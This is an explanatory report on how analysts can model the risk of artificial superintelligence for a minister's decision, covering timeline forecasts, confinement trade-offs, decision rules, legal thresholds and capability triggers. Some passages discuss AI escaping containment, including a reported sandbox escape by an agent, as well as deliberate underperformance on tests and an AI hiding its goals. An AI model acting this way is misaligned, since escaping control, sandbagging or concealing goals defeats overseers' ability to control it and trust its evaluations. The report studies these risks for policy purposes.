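| August | November 2027 | January 2030 | AI's effect on programmers' speed, and company revenue |

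Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) listed their reasons for the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had switched to a newer version of METR's data and added three AI models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the task length required of an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a simple exponential trend, that last judgement alone would bring the date forward by about six months. Because the reasons are listed separately, a sceptic can accept the new data but reject that judgement.

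*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) presents a simplified version with three inputs, which anyone can test. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested after an adjustment, the date would be November 2027. If the current speed-up were only 1.2 times, the top of the range in a METR study, the date would be May 2029. These two changes, made separately, give dates 18 months apart.

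The forecasters found it encouraging that three methods, based on time horizons, speed-ups and revenue, gave similar dates. But they had chosen the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The November revision was the largest. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was under 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder, would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027.

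In one method, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. This gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Filtering is a legitimate way to update, but here it relies on a small and unusual fraction of the model's runs. If the model gave this speedup a low probability because its structure is wrong, those runs may be wrong too. The forecasters also used simpler extrapolations, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027. They looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

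Tadepalli thinks they updated too far. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the main explanation, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. He calculates that doubling the growth rate of that computing power would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. He also thinks people's reactions to the evidence have been suspiciously one-sided.

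All three of the 2026 revisions moved towards earlier dates, but this is weak evidence that the forecasters update too slowly. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, and the December 2025 revision moved towards later dates. The November miss is more serious, though the forecasters deserve credit for publishing a probability that could embarrass them and for describing the result as a failure of the model. The minister's analysts should use the revisions to raise P2 and widen its range, but should not plan around February 2027.

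### Whether the numbers are speculation presented as science

Critics object that estimates of this kind are speculation presented as science, even when the calculation contains no mistakes. In their account, someone guesses six probabilities, multiplies them, runs 10,000 simulations and publishes a figure that looks precise. The procedure looks like the one engineers use for pumps with failure records, so readers trust the result about as much. Peer reviewers can check the arithmetic and the citations, but they can't check whether a guess such as P5 = 0.6 is right.

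People who build risk models share part of this concern. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that extra complexity was justified when the data were so poor, and thought that very detailed models could give a false sense of accuracy. For example, adding a branch to a fault tree makes the tree look more thorough even if the analyst had to invent every number on that branch.

The usual reply is that people who decide without a model rely on the same guesses but don't state them. Suppose the minister would refuse any project with a risk above 1%, but permits this one without asking for an estimate. She has in effect judged the risk to be below 1%. If she accepts the analysts' other five figures, she must also believe that P5 is below 0.15, meaning that an ASI with bad goals would very probably correct them by itself. She may not believe that, and without the model she would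 not have noticed the conflict.

This is a good reason to write down the steps, but a weaker reason to publish the total. Unlike an unstated guess, a published total can appear in headlines and persuade a parliament that scientists have measured the danger. The Reactor Safety Study's method survived criticism much better than the confident comparisons that officials drew from its results. The reply also wrongly assumes that every decision rests on a hidden probability. A minister could forbid the project because nobody has shown it to be safe, or because the decision would be hard to reverse, without having a figure in mind. An experienced official's overall judgement may also take account of things that the model leaves out, such as how other governments would respond.

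The critics are therefore right to object to single headline figures for ASI risk, but analysts should still use numbers. Without them, these analysts could not have found that transfer matters more than any of the six factors. They should publish the diagram, the ranges and the cases in which the minister's decision would change, and say which inputs are judgements.

### Signs of a bad model

Unexplained precision is the easiest fault to spot. If the inputs are round numbers such as 0.6 and 0.5, a result of 4.09% has at least one digit too many. A result with no range is worse, and a very narrow range is a reason to check whether the modellers drew every input independently.

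It is also a bad sign if a result agrees with a famous estimate only because that estimate supplied some of the inputs, as in the bowtie model. The same is true if modellers change a figure between versions without recording why, or publish a result that only they can reproduce. An estimate of total risk is probably too low if the model covers only a few scenarios, and probably too high if it adds up the risks of overlapping ones.

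The most serious fault is an estimate that no evidence could change. A reader can check for this by asking the modellers which finding would halve their estimate and which would double it. If an AI failing a safety test would raise the estimate, passing must lower it, even if only from 20% to 18.5%. Some modellers count bad behaviour as proof that an AI is dangerous and good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. No test could lower their estimate, so the tests they cite don't support it.

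## Using the model to make decisions

The minister has to choose one of her three options by 30 June 2027, and she can't do that from a single estimate of the total risk. Her analysts need to run the model once for each option, changing only the parameters that the option would affect, and compare the results. They also need to know what she wants to achieve. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management*, divide a decision into options, which include doing nothing, and objectives. They point out that the objectives are unusually awkward for ASI. A safe ASI might solve many of society's problems, so preventing one could mean losing those benefits, and if it were sentient, its own welfare might count too.

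### How strongly to confine an AI

In 2017, Baum and colleagues used ASI-PATH to think about *confinement*, or restricting an AI's contact with the outside world, for example by disconnecting it from the internet. Confinement should lower P3, the chance that containment fails. But it might raise P4, the chance that human attempts to make the AI's goals safe will fail, because an AI cut off from people has fewer chances to learn what they value. An AI might learn human values from records of human decisions, much as it learns to recognise faces by studying many images with help from human trainers.

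Baum and colleagues didn't estimate the size of either effect, so all the values for a confined AI in this table are invented. The first row uses their weighted averages of Bostrom's and Goertzel's views, with P1, P2 and P6 set to 1.

| | P3 | P4 | P5 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra confinement | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.905 | 0.254 |
| Strong confinement, some harm to learning | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.905 | 0.204 |
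| Strong confinement, severe harm to learning | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.258 |
| Moderate confinement | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.905 | 0.206 |

Strong confinement cuts the risk by a fifth if it raises P4 to 0.75, but makes the risk slightly worse if it raises P4 to 0.95. It divides P3 by 1.7, so it reduces the risk as long as it multiplies P4 by less than 1.7. The break-even value of P4 is therefore 0.51 × 0.55 ÷ 0.30 = 0.935. This makes the experts' task easier, because they only have to judge whether P4 would be above or below that value. Intermediate options are also worth considering. On these numbers, moderate confinement (last row) reduces the risk almost as much as strong confinement does in the best case, without the danger of severely harming learning.

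The same calculation helps to explain why Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about confinement. Bostrom has suggested a single international project whose scientists could communicate with the outside world only through one carefully vetted channel. Goertzel argues that an open project would be safer, because an AI that deals with many people as it changes itself is less likely to develop in an unexpected direction. Baum and colleagues assigned Bostrom a P3 of 0.6 and a P4 of 0.9. With those values, cutting P3 to 0.30 would reduce the risk even if P4 rose to 1, since attempts at safe goals would probably have failed anyway. With Goertzel's values of 0.5 and 0.4, the same cut would increase the risk if P4 rose above 0.67. Two people could therefore agree about how confinement affects an AI but disagree about whether to use it.

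Developers might avoid much of the trade-off by putting a large collection of human decisions and ethical reflections inside the enclosure, as Baum and colleagues suggest, so that the AI could learn from it without outside contact. If that worked, P4 would hardly rise and strong confinement would be clearly better. P4 might still rise somewhat, though, because it applies only to AIs that escape, and an AI that escapes a strong enclosure is probably cleverer than one that escapes a weak one.

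### What it is worth to find out

Suppose the minister must choose between strong confinement and none, and thinks it equally likely that strong confinement would raise P4 to 0.75 or to 0.95. Without further research, she should choose confinement, since its average risk is (0.204 + 0.258) ÷ 2 = 0.231, compared with 0.254 without it. If she could find out which case was true before choosing, she would still confine the AI in the first case but not in the second, reducing her average risk to (0.204 + 0.254) ÷ 2 = 0.229.

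The difference, about 0.002, is the *expected value of perfect information*. It is small because the information would change her choice in only one of the two cases, and in that case would lower the risk by only 0.004.

Because no real study provides perfect information, Barrett and Baum treat the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what research is worth. Suppose a study would identify the true case 80% of the time. If it indicated severe harm, the minister would consider that case 80% likely, and the average risk with confinement would be (0.2 × 0.204) + (0.8 × 0.258) = 0.247. This is still below 0.254, so she would confine the AI whatever the study found, and the study would be worth nothing for this decision. She would change her mind only if she were more than 92.5% sure of severe harm. The study may help with other decisions, but the minister shouldn't delay this one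 for it.

Putting a price on the benefit doesn't help much either. Barrett and Baum report that published estimates of the value of preventing human extinction range from $600 trillion to infinity. If the catastrophe in this example were extinction, even the lowest estimate would make a reduction of 0.002 worth $1.2 trillion, which would justify almost any research project. They suggest using *cost-effectiveness analysis* instead to find the cheapest way to reduce the risk without putting a value on the catastrophe.

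They compare safety research with persuading the major governments to give up ASI. A worldwide ban might reduce the risk more, but enforcement would be expensive and society would lose the benefits of ASI and perhaps of related, narrower AI. Suppose research costing $10 billion would cut the minister's 4.1% risk by half a percentage point, while a ban would cut it by 3.5 points at a total cost of $1 trillion. Research is much better value, at $20 billion per point compared with about $290 billion for the ban. But research leaves the risk at 3.6%, and only the ban gets it below her 1% limit. She can use cost-effectiveness to decide what to do first, but she needs to compare the remaining risk with her limit to judge whether she has done enough.

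### Why models can agree on the best option

Two models can give different estimates of the risk but rank the options in the same order, because many uncertain parameters affect every option equally. In the confinement example, P1, P2, P5 and P6 are the same with and without confinement. If P2 (someone builds a seed AI) is 0.3 instead of 1, the risk falls from 0.254 to 0.076 without confinement and from 0.204 to 0.061 with it, so confinement still cuts the risk by a fifth. Two teams whose estimates differ a hundredfold because of P2 would still agree that confinement is the better choice if they agreed on P3 and P4.

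Jackson and colleagues go further and suggest that agreement across models may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. This seems right when the minister is choosing between precautions of similar cost. It is less convincing when she is deciding whether to take an expensive precaution at all, because cutting the risk by a fifth removes five percentage points if the risk is 25% but only 0.05 points if it is 0.25%.

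Rankings are also less reliable when the options act on different parts of the model. Barrett and Baum discuss covert action by security agencies against dangerous projects, similar to the Stuxnet computer virus that reportedly damaged Iran's nuclear programme. This might slow the targeted project and so lower P2, but it could also make the project's leaders more determined and lead other developers to hide their work, which would make containment harder to check and raise P3. A team that left out the effect on P3 would rank covert action too highly, as would any team that copied its diagram.

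### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Decision theorists call it *deep uncertainty* when people can't agree on the right model or on how likely each model is to be right. The minister is in this position. The table gives the risk of catastrophe by 2050 for each of her options under three models. The figures for permitting the project come from her analysts' earlier results, and the rest are invented. The last column weights the three models at 30%, 50% and 20%.

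| Option | Safety findings transfer to an ASI | They don't transfer, and foreign rivals are far behind | They don't transfer, and a careless foreign rival is close behind | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 0.24% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| Permit inside tested containment | 0.15% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Forbid for a year and monitor | 0.20% | 2.0% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

In the third model, anything that slows the home developer makes the careless rival more likely to build the first ASI, so forbidding the project is the most dangerous choice.

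If the minister goes by *expected value*, she picks the option with the lowest weighted average, which is to forbid the project. This is the natural rule for someone who trusts the weights. If she put more than about 30% on the third model, containment would have the lower average and she would choose that instead. The analysts should tell her about this threshold, since there is little evidence for any particular weight. A wide gap between Belief and Plausibility would be a sign that the evidence is weak.

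*Precaution* has at least two meanings. One is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. The worst cases are 5.8%, 6.0% and 8.0%, so under this rule the minister would permit the project without containment. These figures all come from the third model, in which her choice makes relatively little difference, so the rule leaves out the second model, in which permitting the project nearly triples the risk. The other meaning is to forbid the project unless the developer can show that it is safe. The developer can't do that here, so the minister would forbid it. This rule is attractive when forbidding a project is safe, but in the third model forbidding this one is riskier than permitting it.

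*Robust decision-making*, which researchers at RAND developed for long-term policy, starts by identifying the options that do acceptably well under many models. Suppose the minister considers an option acceptable if it is never more than two percentage points worse than the best available. Permitting the project fails this test because it is 3.8 points worse than forbidding it in the second model, and forbidding it fails because it is 2.2 points worse than permitting it in the third. Only containment passes, since it is never more than 1.5 points worse than the best option. In practice, analysts run hundreds or thousands of versions of a model instead of three, and then look for the conditions in which the chosen option does badly.

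That last step is the most useful because it can improve the options. Containment compares worst with the alternatives when rivals are far behind, so the minister could require containment now and add a pause if she learned that no rival was close. If she knew before choosing which of the three models was right, her average risk would fall by about a sixth, from 2.7% to 2.2%. In the confinement example, perfect information reduced the risk by less than a hundredth. The minister should therefore spend more on learning about foreign projects than on studying how confinement affects an AI's education.

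Some precautions are robust because they don't depend on knowing what the AI is like. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, observe that researchers still have a limited understanding of how an AI's abilities and inclinations contribute to a loss of control. They recommend that organisations concentrate on what they can control directly: where they use an AI, what resources they give it and what they authorise it to do. An AI with fewer permissions should be safer whether or not current findings transfer, but it will also be less useful.

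The minister cannot leave the decision to any rule. Expected value requires weights that she may not believe, a single pessimistic model can dominate worst-case reasoning, and the two-point margin in the robust test was as much a judgement as the weights. For a decision like this one, the robust approach is probably the best place to start, because the analysts can put off arguing about weights until they know whether the weights matter, and the minister can skip that argument if one option is best in every model.

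### Thresholds in law

None of the three options in the table gets the average risk below the minister's 1% limit, partly because foreign developers contribute to the risk. She can use the limit to judge that a situation is unacceptable and still not know what to do about it. Legislators have nonetheless begun to write rules around thresholds, and some of these rules require developers to model their risks.

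The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. The research centre CSET describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most advanced models commit to a framework for keeping "systemic" risks acceptable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Stix and colleagues note that loss of control is one of these risks. Jackson and colleagues add that signatories must use "state of the art" methods for both risk modelling and risk estimation, but that the Code doesn't define the state of the art and researchers haven't agreed on one.

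The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), allows a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A simple risk model could meet that standard for an AI that is obviously too weak to be dangerous, but probably no existing risk model could meet it for an AI that designs its own successors.

California and New York have passed their own laws. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish their assessments and precautions. Stix and colleagues note that the law also counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks for severe harms, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, and to report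 serious incidents.

Like the minister's specification, the figures in SB 53 describe how much harm counts. They don't limit the probability of that harm, and the word "plausibly" doesn't set a numerical limit either. A regulator who received a well-made model showing a 0.5% chance of 50 deaths would still have to decide whether 0.5% was too high. Touzet and colleagues think that decision should be made through democratic deliberation, and say that modellers can only clarify which choices policymakers have to make.

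### Why a lower bound cannot certify safety

Suppose the law did set a limit of 1%, and a developer submitted a model with a result of 0.6%. If the model covers only some of the pathways to catastrophe, the missing ones could add another 0.4% and bring the true risk up to the limit, so the regulator can't conclude that the project is safe. If the result had been 3%, however, she could conclude that the project was over the limit without looking for the missing pathways, because they would only raise the figure.

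An incomplete model can therefore justify refusing permission but not granting it. This assumes that the estimates for the pathways it covers are sound. If the modellers exaggerated those estimates, the total could be too high even though some pathways are missing.

Risk models usually cover only some of the possible scenarios, and Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody has objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, where analysts share a detailed catalogue of attackers' methods, and no equivalent catalogue exists for loss of control. To certify safety, a developer would need to calculate an upper bound on the risk by choosing a cautious value for each parameter and adding an allowance for pathways that nobody has thought of. For an ASI, a realistic allowance might by itself exceed the risk limit.

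Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against the worst events. For example, an engineer may have to show that a structure will survive a specified load, however unlikely that load is. Touzet and colleagues want the same for AI but concede that its opacity makes strong guarantees difficult. In the meantime, the minister could impose a fixed rule on people instead of on the AI, such as requiring two named officials to approve each new training run. The rule wouldn't guarantee safety, but inspectors could check whether the developer had followed it.

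### What a trigger needs

Regulators have to act on a threshold before a catastrophe happens, so they need a *trigger*, a measurable signal for when to act. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about one candidate, *perplexity*.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which they call the *loss*, and a lower loss means better predictions. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems and behaving well.

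Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in November. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called perplexity a good candidate for one such measure and thanked OpenAI for publishing figures that could help its competitors.

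On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and requiring proof of adequate safeguards before a developer passes each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to developers that didn't.

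Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, partly because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The Japanese news site oaoage summarises them in *Anthropic の研究* (2026): loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the figure by changing the training or the test format, and a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

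Kaplan's figures support the first objection well.

| Model | Loss | Score on an index of capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If regulators had set a limit of 0.90, GPT-4.5 would have crossed it but o3, the more capable model, would not have. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had made a similar argument about rules based on computing power, noting that different kinds of training turn computing power into ability at different rates.

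Kaplan is right that loss alone would be a bad trigger, but Pachocki had asked for other measurements as well. Loss also has an advantage over the tests in the minister's evidence log, because deliberate underperformance is probably harder when a model is predicting ordinary text and the developer hasn't yet trained it to pursue any task. Unlike many benchmarks, loss also has no obvious ceiling that models will soon reach.

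A good trigger has to change when the danger changes, which loss only partly does, and early enough for someone to act. Developers shouldn't be able to improve their figure without becoming safer, or escape the limit by switching to a riskier method. Outsiders must also be able to check and compare the figures. Loss doesn't currently meet this last requirement, because each company measures it with its own code, and oaoage reports that only the slopes of the curves are comparable.

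Like a benchmark score, a loss of 0.70 is only an input to a risk model. The minister's analysts would have to ask their experts what P3 and P4 would be for an AI at that level, and set the limit where the risk becomes unacceptable. Other measurements are more directly related to the model's parameters. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first is already in the minister's evidence log, and the second would be relevant to P3.

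Regulators could combine several measures and act when any one of them crosses its limit. Suppose each of three independent measures has a 70% chance of detecting a dangerous model in time and a 10% chance of a false alarm for a safe one. Acting on any of the three would catch 97% of dangerous models but stop 27% of safe ones. Requiring all three would stop only 0.1% of safe models but catch only 34% of dangerous ones. Given the harm an ASI could do, acting on any one measure seems better, provided that a trigger leads to a review or a short pause instead of a permanent ban. Constantin reports that an AI agent's escape from a sandbox led OpenAI to halt work on its strongest models for a time in September, including their training and testing. The company said this came "at a real competitive cost", which is why it wants shared rules.

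### Who should build, check and publish the model

OpenAI and Anthropic would both have to obey any limit they helped to design, which is a good reason for someone else to make the final choice. Risk models have the same problem, because the developer who knows the most about an AI also has the most to lose from a high estimate of its risk.

Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators require developers to build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also wanted developers to produce at least a basic model, which outside evaluators could then challenge or extend using their own information. For a decision as large as the minister's, it would be safer if her own analysts built the overall model and the developer supplied evidence for the parts it knows best, mainly P3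 and P4. A developer that chose the diagram could leave out a pathway, and an auditor who checked only the numbers might not notice.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors at random, so that a developer can't pick a lenient one. The EU Code requires independent evaluation, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, one for a model that is "similarly safe" to another that already complies and one for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. The first relies partly on similar benchmark performance, which is a weak basis for an exemption if two models with similar scores could have different goals.

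Evaluators' access matters as much as their independence. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" among the principles that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed for legislation. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows the value and limits of such arrangements. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

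Some secrecy is justified. Barrett and Baum advise against publishing information that would help someone cause harm, deliberately or accidentally, unless it is obvious or easily available elsewhere. A detailed account of how the developer's containment could fail would be a clear example. The workshop's participants favoured *tiered disclosure*, in which the public sees the main findings while trusted technical bodies see the detailed scenarios and numbers. They thought a model's structure was often more useful to others than its exact values, and less sensitive. The minister could publish her diagram, the ranges for the six factors and the ranking of her options, but share the evidence on P3 only with her security agencies and the auditors.

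People may also hide what they know for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. Participants suggested legal protection for anyone who reports a risk in good faith before a fix is ready. They pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because aviation companies were reluctant to share data directly with their regulator.

If several governments and companies build models, someone has to compare them. The workshop considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which combines the results of many independent climate models. But the IPCC works by consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. Jackson and colleagues say it has historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. AI developers and the countries that host them would have similar reasons to prefer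 low figures. A smaller expert body might resist that pressure better, but it could have more trouble winning trust or obtaining information. Any such body should publish the disagreements between models as well as any agreed figure.

### Questions to ask a modeller

The minister doesn't need to follow every calculation to find out whether a model can support her decision. She can ask her analysts these questions:

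1. Which parameters would each of my options change, and in which direction? An option that improves one parameter and leaves everything else untouched probably has a side effect that nobody has modelled.
2. At what value of which parameter would a different option become the best one? In the confinement example, the answer is a P4 of 0.935.
3. Does the ranking of the options stay the same if the total risk is ten times lower? If it does, is the best option still worth its cost?
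4. Is this figure a best estimate, a lower bound or an upper bound? Only an upper bound can show that a project is under the limit.
5. Under which model does the option you recommend do worst, and could we change the option to fix that?
6. What could we learn before 30 June that would change my choice, and how reliable would the finding have to be?
7. After I decide, what will you measure, what reading should make me reconsider, and could the developer change that reading without becoming any safer?
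8. Who supplied the evidence, who paid for the model, who tried to find fault with it, and what did they ask you to leave out?
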